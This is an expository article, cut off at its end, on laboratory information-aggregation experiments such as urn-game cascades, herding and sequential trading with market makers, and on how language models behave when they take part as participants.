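# Information aggregation experiments with language model agents as participants

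## Information aggregation experiments and how language models take part

Information aggregation is the process by which a price, a vote or a group decision comes to reflect knowledge scattered among the participants. Economists and psychologists have studied it in the laboratory for decades. They give each member of a group a piece of evidence, let the group act under fixed rules, and check how much of the evidence the result reflects. Since 2024, researchers have run these experiments using as participants large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

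### One fact, five clues

Suppose a shipment of parts is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Five inspectors each run one test, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. The tests' errors are independent, and each inspector sees only their own result, which economists call a private signal. An inspector working alone will be right 70% of the time. If the five share their results and go with the majority, they will be right 84% of the time, and eleven inspectors doing the same would be right 92% of the time. If four of the five copy the first inspector's answer instead, the group will be right only 70% of the time.

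Bayes' rule gives the worth of each result. In its odds form the rule is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a result is when the parts are faulty than when they are sound. For a "faulty" result it is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The odds start at 1:1, so one "faulty" result moves them to 7:3, a probability of 70%. A second moves them to 49:9 (84%) and a third to 343:27 (93%). A "sound" result multiplies the odds by 3/7, which cancels one "faulty" result. After *f* "faulty" results and *s* "sound" results, the odds that the shipment is faulty are (7/3)^(*f* − *s*). Only the difference between the two counts matters, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the theory. Four results against one therefore justify 93% confidence, and three against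 two justify 70%, the same as a single result.

The pooled-information benchmark is the decision or price that a group would reach if it pooled all its private signals and used them correctly. This can differ from the truth. Five inspectors who pool perfectly will still be wrong 16% of the time, even though they could not have aggregated their information any better. A group can also be right without aggregating anything, for example when everyone copies a first inspector who happened to be right.

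### Sequences, markets, discussions and votes

Most of the experiments make it harder to share evidence than it would be for inspectors around a table, who could just read out their results. Participants have to convey their evidence through choices, prices or conversation.

In sequential tasks, participants choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran the classic experiment with human participants, using draws from an unseen urn as signals. A few early choices can outweigh every later signal. In markets, participants buy and sell a security whose payoff depends on the fact in question, and a trader who sees the price rise can infer that someone has good news. Plott and Sunder published the standard experiment with human traders in 1988. Prices become inaccurate when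 traders misread what other people's orders reveal.

Discussion lets participants share their evidence, but groups tend to talk about facts everyone already has and leave out a decisive fact that only one member knows. Stasser and Titus studied this failure in human groups in 1985. Voting requires no exchange between participants, only a count of their answers, but extra voters add little when they all tend to be wrong on the same questions.

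### Herding and cascades

Early choices can do damage even when everyone reasons well. If inspectors in a queue each announce a verdict without showing their test results, the first announces whatever her test showed. The second does too, because a result that agrees with her verdict raises the odds, and one that disagrees returns them to 1:1, where he may as well trust his own test. Everyone behind them can therefore work out both results. If both verdicts are "faulty", the third inspector faces odds of 49:9 in favour of "faulty" before she looks at her own result. A result of "sound" only lowers them to 7:3, so she announces "faulty" either way. The fourth inspector learns nothing from her verdict, faces the same 49:9 odds, and also announces "faulty" whatever the test shows.

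This is an information cascade, in which participants take the same action whatever their private signals are. The first two inspectors start a correct cascade with probability 0.49 and a wrong one with probability 0.09; otherwise their verdicts cancel and the next two start afresh. A long enough queue therefore settles on the right verdict 84% of the time (0.49 out of 0.58). Adding a thousand more inspectors would not change that figure, whereas pooling the results of a thousand more tests would bring the group very close to certainty. Bikhchandani and colleagues attribute this loss of accuracy to an externality, because each person chooses in order to be right rather than to inform those who come after.

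Herding means following the majority of earlier actions, in particular against one's own evidence. The third inspector herds if her test showed "sound" and she announces "faulty" anyway. If her test showed "faulty", her verdict matches her evidence, but she is still in a cascade because the opposite result would not have changed her verdict. A participant can also herd when no cascade is justified, for instance by disregarding a strong signal because one predecessor disagreed.

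Some economists use "herd" for any lasting run of identical actions, but such a run does not establish a cascade. Krishnamurthy (2010), in *Quickest Time Herding and Detection for Optimal Social Learning*, distinguishes the two by the public belief, meaning the probability that an observer would infer from the actions alone. This belief stops changing in a cascade but can keep changing in a mere run, because a participant with a strong enough contrary signal would have acted differently, and the fact that nobody did is informative. In his model every cascade produces a run, but not every run is a cascade. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, told the two apart in people by asking for their beliefs as well as their choices. With language models, an experimenter can use a cruder check by rerunning the same prompt with only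 the private signal reversed and seeing whether the choice changes.

A runaway cascade is a feedback loop in which early choices attract later ones until the outcome departs from what participants would choose independently. It does not require private signals. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) look for runaway cascades among models that recommend songs while seeing how often earlier models recommended each one.

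### Why run it in a laboratory

When a real market or committee gets something wrong, an outsider can rarely tell whether its members failed to pool what they knew or never had the evidence. An experimenter who hands out the signals knows the true state and who held which signal, and so can compute the benchmark and measure how far the group fell short of it. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) make the same case for testing groups of models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. They argue that nobody can tell whether a discussion helped without controlling who knows what and having a known answer.

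The benchmark depends on the task. For the inspectors, it is a probability calculated with Bayes' rule. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) divides among three traders three yes-or-no signals that together determine a security's value. The pooled-information price is then exactly 0 or 1, and any other final price is an error. Li and colleagues write their clues as ordinary sentences, which no formula can combine, so they measure the benchmark by giving one model all the facts. Across 15 models, single agents given all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.1% for groups that had to assemble the same facts through discussion. Unlike a computed benchmark, a measured one includes the model's own reasoning mistakes, but those mistakes cannot account for the fifty-point gap.

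There is no correct choice of song, so Hashemi and colleagues compare each population with an independent world, in which copies of the same model choose among the same songs without seeing anyone else's recommendations. This comparison can show that social influence changed the outcome, but not that the group missed a truth its members could have found.

### How a model becomes a participant

A language model takes in and produces text, so the whole experiment has to be run in text, starting with a prompt that gives the instructions. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt for an asset market that mirrors the instruction video they showed to human traders. It introduces the model as a subject in a trading experiment, endows it with 100 units of cash and 4 shares, and explains dividends, interest and the 30 trading periods with a worked example. The prompt ends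 with a template in JSON, a format that programs can read, with blanks for price forecasts and for orders to buy or sell. A separate program collects the completed templates, calculates the market price, updates everyone's holdings and writes the next round of prompts.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program has to rewrite the prompt each time. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation only because the software resends the whole conversation with every new message. Galanis builds a new prompt for every turn, containing the rules, the trader's private signal, the history of trades and comments, and the trader's current portfolio. He also has the program calculate how far various trades would move the price, so that if the traders fail to pool their information, arithmetic errors are less likely to be the cause. The model loses anything it worked out in an earlier round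 unless it wrote it down. Henning and colleagues therefore give it two text files, one for plans and one for insights, which it can edit and which carry over to the next round.

This arrangement makes it easy to keep each participant's information private. Twenty participants may all be the same model, but each call contains only what the program puts into it, and one copy has no access to another's signal.

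Payment also exists only as text in the prompt, whereas a human subject would take the money home. Henning and colleagues tell the models that good decisions might earn "a considerable amount of money", at a rate of one US dollar for 200 units of cash, and that the top priority is to maximise total earnings. The wording of such instructions can matter. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025), a paper on making models play more like people, reports an earlier result from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. The models came closer to human play when the instructions named the amount at stake but did not tell them to maximise profit. Galanis varies the wording as an experimental treatment, telling some traders to maximise their gain in the current round and others to maximise it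 over the whole market.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting called temperature governs how it draws from those probabilities. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that low values make the output more predictable and high values make it more varied. At temperature 1 the model uses its probabilities unchanged, so an option with a 70% chance comes up 70% of the time. At 0.5 that option would come up about 84% of the time, and near zero almost always. Galanis uses 1, the default in many systems. Even at this setting, one model's answers may vary little. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) asked GPT-4 a question about price rises a hundred times under each of 24 conditions, at temperature 1. In about half of the conditions,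 all hundred answers were identical. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) also notes that models' answers vary less than those of human subjects.

Researchers add variety with personas, short descriptions of a character placed in the prompt. Horton and colleagues used lines as brief as "You are a socialist". Hashemi and colleagues gave each agent demographic attributes and favourite music genres, which let them create 168,480 agents from only 13 models. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), ten copies of GPT-5.2 trade on private signals, five described as having high risk tolerance and five as having medium risk tolerance. The author prefers these descriptions to a formula for risk, arguing that laboratory experimenters also have to work with whatever preferences their subjects bring.

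The other source of variety is using different models. Homogeneous groups consist of copies of one model, and mixed groups combine several. Eight of Galanis's twelve original teams of three are homogeneous and four are mixed. Henning and colleagues ran some markets with 20 copies of a single model and others with four copies of each of six models. This choice affects aggregation because copies share their training and may well share their blind spots, in which case they would tend to repeat each other's errors rather than correct them.

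Experimenters must also decide whether to run the other participants or invent their choices. Some show a single model an invented summary of its peers' choices, which costs little and gives the experimenter full control. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of such studies, found that herding reported under one such design shrank, and sometimes vanished, when the model had to gather its peers' views from a live discussion.

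### Stand-ins for people, or subjects in their own right

Most early interest in using language models as experimental subjects came from people who wanted to learn about humans. In 2023 the economist John Horton proposed treating a language model as a *Homo silicus*, a computational model of a person that a researcher can give information and preferences and place in a scenario. He argued that models learn from an enormous record of people buying, bargaining and explaining themselves, and that developers train them to respond much as a person would. A simulated experiment takes minutes and costs next to nothing, so a researcher could test many designs before paying human subjects. Horton tested the idea on GPT-3. In the 2026 version, which uses newer models, he and his co-authors still hold that findings about people need to be confirmed with people, and they say explicitly that studying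 the models' own behaviour is a different project.

The main concern here is research that studies language model agents "as the object of analysis in their own right", as Alavi and Nozari (2026) put it in *When Agents Shop for You*. Their reason for studying these agents is that they increasingly act in real economic settings. Galanis points to the trading platform Robinhood, which announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. Hashemi and colleagues have in mind recommender systems and automated evaluation, where one model's output becomes another's input.

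Researchers who want models to stand in for human subjects and those who expect models to do the trading can read the same data in opposite ways. Henning and colleagues found that most of their models priced an asset close to its computed worth in a market where people reliably produce bubbles. They concluded that models should not replace human subjects in such studies, or even be used to pilot them. Those who expect models to do the trading would see the same prices as fairly good news. They can still use human results to judge how hard a task is. Galanis's markets broke down when traders had to reason more than about two steps into what others know, and human subjects tend to reach their limit at around the same depth.

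## Guessing in sequence from a private clue and other people's guesses

Two economics papers from 1992 explain how sensible people who choose in turn can fail to use most of their combined information. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts with a slight leaning towards A. Each of 100 diners has a private tip of equal quality, and 99 of the tips favour B. If the one diner with a tip for A chooses first, she goes to A. The second diner can infer her tip, which cancels his own tip for B, so he follows the initial leaning and also goes to A. He would have gone there with either tip, so the third diner learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision. The same is true for every later diner, so all 100 eat at A.

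Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, set out the version most experiments use. The queue of inspectors is an example, with two equally likely states and private clues that are right with probability *q* = 0.7. Arghal, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering the Herd*, state the decision rule in terms of the public belief *b*, the probability of one of the states given the earlier choices alone. A person acts on their own clue when *b* lies between 1 − *q* and *q*. Outside that range, the earlier choices outweigh any single clue, so the person makes the same choice whatever their clue is.

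### Why the third player should copy

Anderson and Holt turned the model into a game with two urns. Urn A holds two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B holds one *a* and two *b*, so a ball's letter matches its urn with probability 2/3. The experimenter picks an urn at random. Six players each see one ball in private, drawn with replacement, and then guess the urn aloud one after another.

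The third player is in the same position as the third inspector, but the numbers are simpler because a clue of this accuracy doubles the odds on the urn it points to. Two guesses of A put the odds on urn A at 4:1, and drawing a *b* ball lowers them to 2:1. She should therefore guess A despite her own ball, since she will then be right two times in three, rather than the one time in three she would be if she followed the ball.

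This calculation assumes that a second player with a conflicting ball, who faces even odds, would have followed the ball. If he would have tossed a coin instead, his guess is weaker evidence. Two guesses of A then give odds of 5:2 rather than 4:1. A *b* ball brings them down to 5:4, which still favors A, so the third player should still copy.

Learning then stops, as it did among the inspectors, and every later player also starts from 4:1. The public belief stays at 80%, which is not overwhelming evidence: a late player who had somehow drawn two *b* balls would be back at even odds. (In a market the argument changes, because each purchase moves the price and makes copying dearer.)

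*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) treats the guesses before a cascade as a random walk. Each guess of A is a step up, each guess of B is a step down, and the walk ends when one urn leads by two. If each clue is correct with probability *q*, the walk ends on the correct urn with probability *q*²/(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²). This is 80% when *q* is 2/3 and 61% when *q* is 5/9, which is slightly better than the 56% a lone player achieves with the weaker clues.

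### What people do with the urns

Human players do form cascades, but less reliably than the theory predicts. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues reexamined 45 of Anderson and Holt's six-player sequences. A cascade formed and held to the end in 64% of them, and in another 27% a cascade formed but a player broke it. Players guessed against the cascade more than a quarter of the time when their own ball contradicted it. They also did so nearly 5% of the time when their ball agreed with it, although neither the ball nor the earlier guesses supported that choice.

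With six players, a cascade has at most four guesses in which to break, so Goeree and colleagues ran the game with queues of 20 and 40 students at Caltech and UCLA, paying a dollar for each right guess and ten cents for each wrong one. In theory, nearly all of these queues should have settled into a permanent cascade. Only 17 of the 206 queues of 20 did so, and 8 of the 116 queues of 40. Players formed cascades, broke them and formed new ones, on average between three and eight times per queue. Cascades were more likely to last when clues were more accurate. An unbroken cascade occurred in 5 of 172 queues with clue accuracy 5/9, in 20 of 150 with accuracy 6/9, and in 28 of 30 in one extra session with accuracy 3/4.

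The breaks carried information, since 84% of the players who broke a cascade held a ball that contradicted it. Goeree and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people make mistakes, but make fewer of them when a mistake would cost more. If π is a player's belief in urn A after seeing the ball, the player guesses A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 − 2π)))

where λ measures how sharply choices respond to beliefs. Take λ = 5 and a public belief of 80%. A player with a contrary ball has π = 0.67 and breaks the cascade about 16% of the time. A player with a matching ball has π = 0.89 and breaks it about 2% of the time. Anyone watching can infer that a breaker probably saw contrary evidence, so the public belief keeps moving. Goeree and colleagues prove that in this model it converges on the truth as the queue grows, which it never does when everyone is perfectly rational. Their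 data point the same way. After a break in a correct cascade, the next one formed on the wrong urn less than 6% of the time, whereas more than 21% of broken incorrect cascades gave way to a correct one.

Later experiments also found that people lean towards their own clue. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), a new experiment on social learning, reports that Weizsäcker pooled the sequential studies in 2010 and found that subjects followed their private information more often than was profitable. More recent work has found a smaller bias, and one study found it only where the clue conflicts with what others did. The individual player loses a little from this bias, but later players gain, because a guess that depends on a private clue gives them information.

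### Nine models and their scripted advisers

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurement of how language models weigh a private clue against earlier guesses. In an earlier cascade study, GPT-4 was asked to explain its choices and described Bayesian reasoning. Zhong and colleagues distrust such explanations, which may only echo scientific text in the training data, so they estimate the weights from the models' behaviour.

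The study tested nine models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Each model played three professional roles. As a clinician, it chose between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis, which started out equally likely. Its private clue was either vomiting, which pointed to appendicitis, or abdominal pain, which pointed to diverticulitis, and the clue was right 66.7% of the time. As a defence lawyer, it predicted acquittal or conviction from a feature of the case that was right 55% of the time. As an investment analyst, it classified start-ups as venture or conservative investments from clues that were right 70% of the time.

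The prompt then listed the verdicts of one to three advisers, labelled as humans or AIs. Each adviser was as accurate as the private clue. The model reasoned step by step, gave its own verdict and stated a confidence between 50 and 100. Every model completed the set of 52 such trials per role three times, for 4,212 answers in total.

Judged by their choices alone, the models handled the third player's problem well. When the evidence favoured one option by a single clue, they chose that option in 94% of medical and legal trials and 85% of investment trials. When the margin was wider, they chose it in 99% to 100% of trials. Their confidence also rose with the strength of the evidence.

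To find out how much each source counted, Zhong and colleagues fitted a weighted version of Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into a sum:

log odds = *w*₁ × private clue + *w*₂ × human advice + *w*₃ × AI advice

A clue or verdict of accuracy *q* contributes ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) if it points to the first option and minus that amount if it points to the second. A constant term, which measures any general leaning toward one option, was close to zero. A perfect Bayesian has all three weights equal to 1. A weight below 1 means that the model treats the source as less accurate than it is, and a weight above 1 means the opposite.

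| | Medical | Legal | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each clue and adviser | 0.667 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Weight on the private clue | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Weight on human advisers | 0.66 | 1.55 | 0.71 |
| Weight on AI advisers | 0.66 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| Share siding with the private clue at even odds | 54% | 40% | 61% |
| Confidence when the clue and two advisers agree | 86% | 68% | 87% |
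| Correct confidence in that case | 89% | 65% | 93% |

In a legal case, the file might lack direct evidence, which favours acquittal, while two experts expect a conviction. Each item changes the log-odds of conviction by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, in the direction it favours. The correct sum is −0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.20, which is a 55% probability of conviction. The estimated weights give −0.81 × 0.20 + 2 × 1.55 × 0.20, or about 0.46, which is 61%. The verdict is the same, but the confidence is too high. If there is only one expert, who disagrees with the file, the correct probability is exactly 50%, while the estimated weights give 54%, slightly favouring the expert.

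To explain the legal result, Zhong and colleagues propose that models normally use other people's verdicts as evidence but, under high uncertainty, also conform for the sake of conforming, as people do when they want a group's approval. They suggest that the models may have absorbed groupthink from human text or learned from training on human ratings that agreeing is safe. They had also predicted that the models would trust human advisers more than AI advisers, but they found no difference in any role.

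The evidence for a change of mechanism is weaker than the weights suggest. Each level of accuracy came with its own story, so the legal setting could be responsible rather than the uncertainty. The models may have treated an experienced lawyer as right more often than the stated 55% of the time. The other two roles suggest that the setting matters, because their accuracies are nearly equal, yet the models gave the private clue less weight than advice in the medical role and more in the investment role. The size of the effect also depends on the scale. When the correct confidence is so close to 50%, a few extra percentage points produce a large weight. The models' confidence was 68% when the correct value was 65%.

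When the private clue and two advisers agree, the weights for the legal and investment roles reproduce the models' reported confidence almost exactly. The medical weights, 0.57 and 0.66, imply 79% confidence, but the models reported 86%, so the models probably discounted medical evidence less than those weights suggest.

Behaviour at even odds matters more for a group than any of this. A player at even odds loses nothing by siding with the others, but hides a clue from everyone behind. In Goeree and colleagues' experiment 85% of the people in this position followed their own ball, against 54% of the models' answers in the medical role, where the accuracy is the same as Anderson and Holt's. If β is the share who follow their clue at even odds, a queue of otherwise perfect players settles on the right answer with probability

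*q*(1 − β(1 − *q*)) / (1 − 2β*q*(1 − *q*))

At *q* = 2/3, this is 77% with the human share and 72% with the models' share. It would be 80% if everyone followed their private clue.

That is a projection, because the models did not guess in sequence. Zhong and colleagues wrote the advisers' verdicts into the prompt, and no model's answer ever reached another model, so no cascade could form. Each verdict stood for a separate piece of evidence, so the correct answer was to count every verdict in full. The design therefore leaves out the hardest part of the real game, which is noticing that later guesses may be copies. If the first two guesses in the urn game match, the third and fourth add no information and should get zero weight. A player who counted ten matching guesses as ten independent clues would arrive at odds of 1,024:1, when the correct odds are 4:1.

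Prompts can also greatly change how much weight models give to the crowd over private information. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, gave four models invented financial scenarios in which the two could conflict. With a neutral, analytical profile, the models followed the crowd somewhat less often than the 65–75% that Yee and Koh take from human cascade experiments. A profile that described the investor as valuing collective wisdom raised the rate to 90%. Here too, each model responded alone to a description of a crowd.

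### How well a single model updates

A model that cannot combine a prior with a sample cannot do well in the urn game, so it helps to know how models perform when there are no other people's guesses to consider. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) used a task that economists have given to people since the 1990s. Two bingo cages contain known mixtures of two kinds of ball, and a die or similar device picks one cage with known probability. The subject sees a sample drawn from that cage, six balls in one version, and says which cage is more likely. In a second version, the subject reports a probability.

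The measure is efficiency, which is the subject's chance of being right divided by the chance for someone who always applies Bayes' rule. Unlike a simple count of correct answers, it falls more for a mistake on an easy case than for one on a close call. People scored above 96%. GPT-3.5 fell short of them by 12.1% in the choice task and 21.9% in the probability task. GPT-4 was about level with people, and GPT-4o beat them by 1% and 3.5%, respectively. In a smaller test, o1, an early reasoning model, scored close to 100%.

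Mu and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning to find where the errors arose. GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior. GPT-4 generally knew that Bayes' rule applied but made mistakes in the algebra. GPT-4o mostly got both right. When players guess in sequence, the earlier guesses supply the prior, so a player who ignored it would always follow the private clue and never join a cascade. That player's guesses would be less accurate than a Bayesian's but would reveal more about the private clue to later players.

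All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones can easily do this kind of arithmetic. But a model that solves a textbook problem may behave differently when the numbers are part of a story. Arghal and colleagues had models play car buyers. Each buyer had an assigned personal profile, received a message of known accuracy about the car, and saw earlier buyers' decisions. Before the full simulation, the researchers tested how one message changed a buyer's belief. The models reacted too little to messages that agreed with what they already believed and too much to messages that contradicted it. As a result, the models needed a stronger public belief than a Bayesian would before they entered a cascade.

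In the urn game, such a bias must be strong to matter. At a public belief of 4:1, the third player stops copying only if a contrary ball shifts her odds by a factor of more than four, which means she counts it as more than two balls. The correct factor is two. A milder bias does not prevent a cascade after two guesses, but it would delay one in a game where the public belief rises in smaller steps. Arghal and colleagues note that human studies have found the same pair of biases. Overweighting the private clue also fits the finding that people cling to their own clue mainly when others contradict it.

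This seems to conflict with the legal trials, in which the models gave advice almost twice the weight of their own clue. The two experiments differ in who speaks (fellow car buyers or legal experts) and in what the evidence looks like, and either difference might explain the conflict. So far, language models have not erred consistently toward either their own evidence or other people's.

### Chains of models

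Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, prove that a chain of agents built on language models ends in an information cascade after a finite number of steps. In each agent, a language model reduces a text, such as a product review, to values for a few variables. A separate Bayesian program then uses these values and the actions of earlier agents to update its belief and take the best action.

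The theorem assumes that all agents estimate the same state, act one at a time, see their predecessors' actions, and update exactly by Bayes' rule. The cascade occurs whether the agents keep their readings private or share a finite number of them. Learning stops for the same reason as in the urn game. A single reading can shift the odds by only a limited amount, and the public belief eventually becomes so strong that even the strongest contrary reading would not change an agent's action.

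Jain and Krishnamurthy also work out how to postpone herding. Agents can reveal their private readings, which helps later agents but reduces their own privacy. The problem is when to stop revealing and let the agents herd. Under some further conditions, the best policy is to reveal readings until the belief crosses a threshold, then stop. They test the approach on product reviews and on identifying people who spread hate speech, using Llama, Mistral and ChatGPT to read the texts.

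How much of this applies to ordinary chatbots depends on the mistakes they make. The Bayesian program never errs, so its cascades never break. Human cascades broke because people erred more often when their own ball contradicted the earlier guesses. A chain of nearly perfect reasoners could therefore end up less accurate than a long line of students. Raising a model's temperature would not be enough to fix this, because random answers can break a cascade but help later players only if they are more likely when the player's clue contradicts it.

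Some evidence from chains of real models suggests that large ones hardly ever disagree with earlier verdicts. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports on models that judge the same application in turn while seeing earlier verdicts. Small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. The paper attributes this to cascades. But models that read the same file would often agree even without seeing each other's verdicts, and because they had no private clues, their verdicts can't be compared with what the pooled clues would support. The low correction rate is more worrying than the high agreement, because it means that later models almost never overturned a wrong first verdict.

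No study appears to have run a full urn game with current models in every seat and counted how often cascades form, break and end on the right urn. The closest existing test is REFLEX, a benchmark that includes a task on private signals and action cascades. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) built REFLEX from 30 classic human studies and ran it on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3. REFLEX scores whether a change in the set-up moves the group's behaviour in the same direction as it moved people's. It does not score how accurately the group guesses, so even a perfect result on the cascade task would leave the main question open.

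The overall results give little reason to assume that models guessing in sequence behave like people. Scores run from −1, when every effect goes the wrong way, to 1. GLM-5.3 scored 0.847 when asked to predict the human result, but 0.453 when copies of it played the participants, which was still the highest score of the eight models. The average over all models was 0.011 for the seven tasks on networks, communication and collective intelligence. GLM-5.3's overall score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 depending on the wording of one shared instruction.

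Another of the sequential tasks shows that a run of identical choices can look like herding even when earlier choices have no influence. Twelve readers vote in turn on a comment about library opening hours, each seeing the score so far. In the human study on which the task is based, an initial upvote led later readers to vote more favourably. In the run that Zheng and colleagues describe, all twelve simulated readers upvoted the comment whether its score started at +1, 0 or −1, so the earlier votes had no effect.

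## Trading in sequence with a noisy signal and a moving price

Copying others is free in the urn game, but in a market each purchase raises the price for the next buyer. Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, showed that this moving price removes any reason to herd if traders are unsure only whether the news about an asset is good or bad. If they are also unsure whether there is any news, herding can be profitable again.

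### How the price removes the reason to herd

In the laboratory version of their model, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders act one at a time, and each can buy or sell one unit or do nothing. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They trade with a market maker, a computerised dealer that starts the price at 50 and keeps it at the asset's expected value given all the trades so far.

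Suppose the first trader has a good signal. She values the asset at 70, so she buys at 50. The dealer infers her signal and raises the price to 70. If the second trader has a bad signal, it cancels hers, so he values the asset at 50 and should sell. If he has a good signal, he values it at 84 and should buy. He follows his signal in both cases, so the dealer learns it from his trade.

At every later step too, a trader with a good signal values the asset above the current price and a trader with a bad signal values it below, so each trade reveals the trader's signal. The price therefore always equals the pooled-information benchmark, as it would if the traders had announced their signals. If the dealer held the price at 50, cascades would form as they do in the urn game.

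### When herding pays

Now suppose that news is rare. There is an 85% chance that nothing has happened, in which case the asset is worth 50 and everyone trades at random. There is a 15% chance of news, in which case 95% of traders have a signal about it. A trader with a signal knows that there is news and treats earlier purchases as well informed. The dealer has no signal and doesn't know whether there is news, so it gives each trade only a 14% chance (0.15 × 0.95) of reflecting a signal. It therefore moves the price more slowly than the informed traders change their valuations.

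| Purchases minus sales | Price when news is certain | Value to a trader with a bad signal | Price when news is uncertain | Value to a trader with a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 54 | 49 |
| 2 | 84 | 70 | 58 | 69 |
| 3 | 93 | 84 | 62 | 83 |

A trader with a bad signal always values the asset below the price when news is certain, but when news is uncertain, two more purchases than sales are enough to push that trader's valuation above the price. The trader then values the asset at 69, can buy it for 58, and should buy regardless of the signal.

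Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, call this optimal herding. They contrast it with suboptimal herding, such as the 2021 rush into GameStop shares, in which a trader follows the crowd at an expected loss. "Optimal" refers to the trader's own profit. Herding can still harm the group, as it did among the inspectors, and it pushes the price the wrong way when the first signals are wrong.

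In the full model the dealer limits this damage by treating a lopsided run of trades as evidence that there is news. With the numbers above, such a dealer would charge 60 after two purchases and 69 after a third by a herding trader. Since 69 is just above what the asset is worth to someone with a bad signal, the herd would end after that one trade. Hansen and Lee's formula omits this learning by keeping the chance of news at 15%, so herding looks profitable for longer. These assumptions aren't enough to produce a large mispricing in theory, but Avery and Zemsky find one when the market is also unsure how good the traders' information is.

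### Finance professionals in London

Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, tested the theory on 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London, in four groups of eight. In each round, everyone who had not yet traded saw the price and stated what they would do if they received a white signal (good news) or a blue one (bad news). The computer then picked one of them, drew a signal and carried out the decision that person had stated for it. The others saw the trade but not the signal. After eight rounds everyone had traded once, and the experimenters converted profits into pounds.

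Because the participants answered for both signals, the experimenters could tell a trader who was copying from one who simply had good news. They sorted the answers into five classes, which Hansen and Lee later used for language models:

| Decision | People, news certain | Models, news certain | People, news uncertain | Models, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on good news, sell on bad | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
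| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade on both | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Do nothing on either | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |
| Sell on good news, buy on bad | 3% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The third class, cascade trading, is called herding when the trade follows the majority of earlier trades and contrarian behaviour when it goes against them. When news was certain, Cipriani and Guarino found little herding among the professionals, as the theory predicts, but also some contrarian behaviour, which the theory does not predict. When news was uncertain, herding became more common, though less than the theory predicts, and contrarian behaviour disappeared.

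In a revised draft, Hansen and Lee (2026) use simulation to estimate how the human cascades split between herding and contrarian trades. When news was uncertain, herding would have been profitable in about 40% of decisions, and the professionals took the opportunity in about 4%. Hansen and Lee also estimate contrarian trades at 2.4%, but Cipriani and Guarino reported none, so the split is only approximate.

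### Four models in the traders' seats

Hansen and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, gave the same task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (run as a reasoning model), Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each group consisted of eight copies of one model. They adapted the prompt from the written instructions for the human players and each round added the current price, the past trades and the agent's own earlier decisions and reasons. They ran four sessions of eight rounds for each model and set the random draws so that every model faced the same asset values and signals.

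Hansen and Lee label the first class of decision "rational". The models made rational decisions 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascade trades made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions, and all of them went against the market. They put the human cascade rate at around 20%, which fits the market where the news was certain better than the other market, where the rate was 12%. In a third market, with the price fixed at 50, the models followed their signals more than 99% of the time.

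The label is misleading when herding is profitable. When news was uncertain, herding was the profitable choice in 37% of the models' decisions, but no model ever herded. The 97% score in that setting includes all of these missed opportunities.

The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed both signals in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71%. Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so in fewer than 40%. They more often acted on one signal and did nothing on the other. Each Claude model traded against the market in about 18% of decisions.

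### Valuing the asset at 70 or 30

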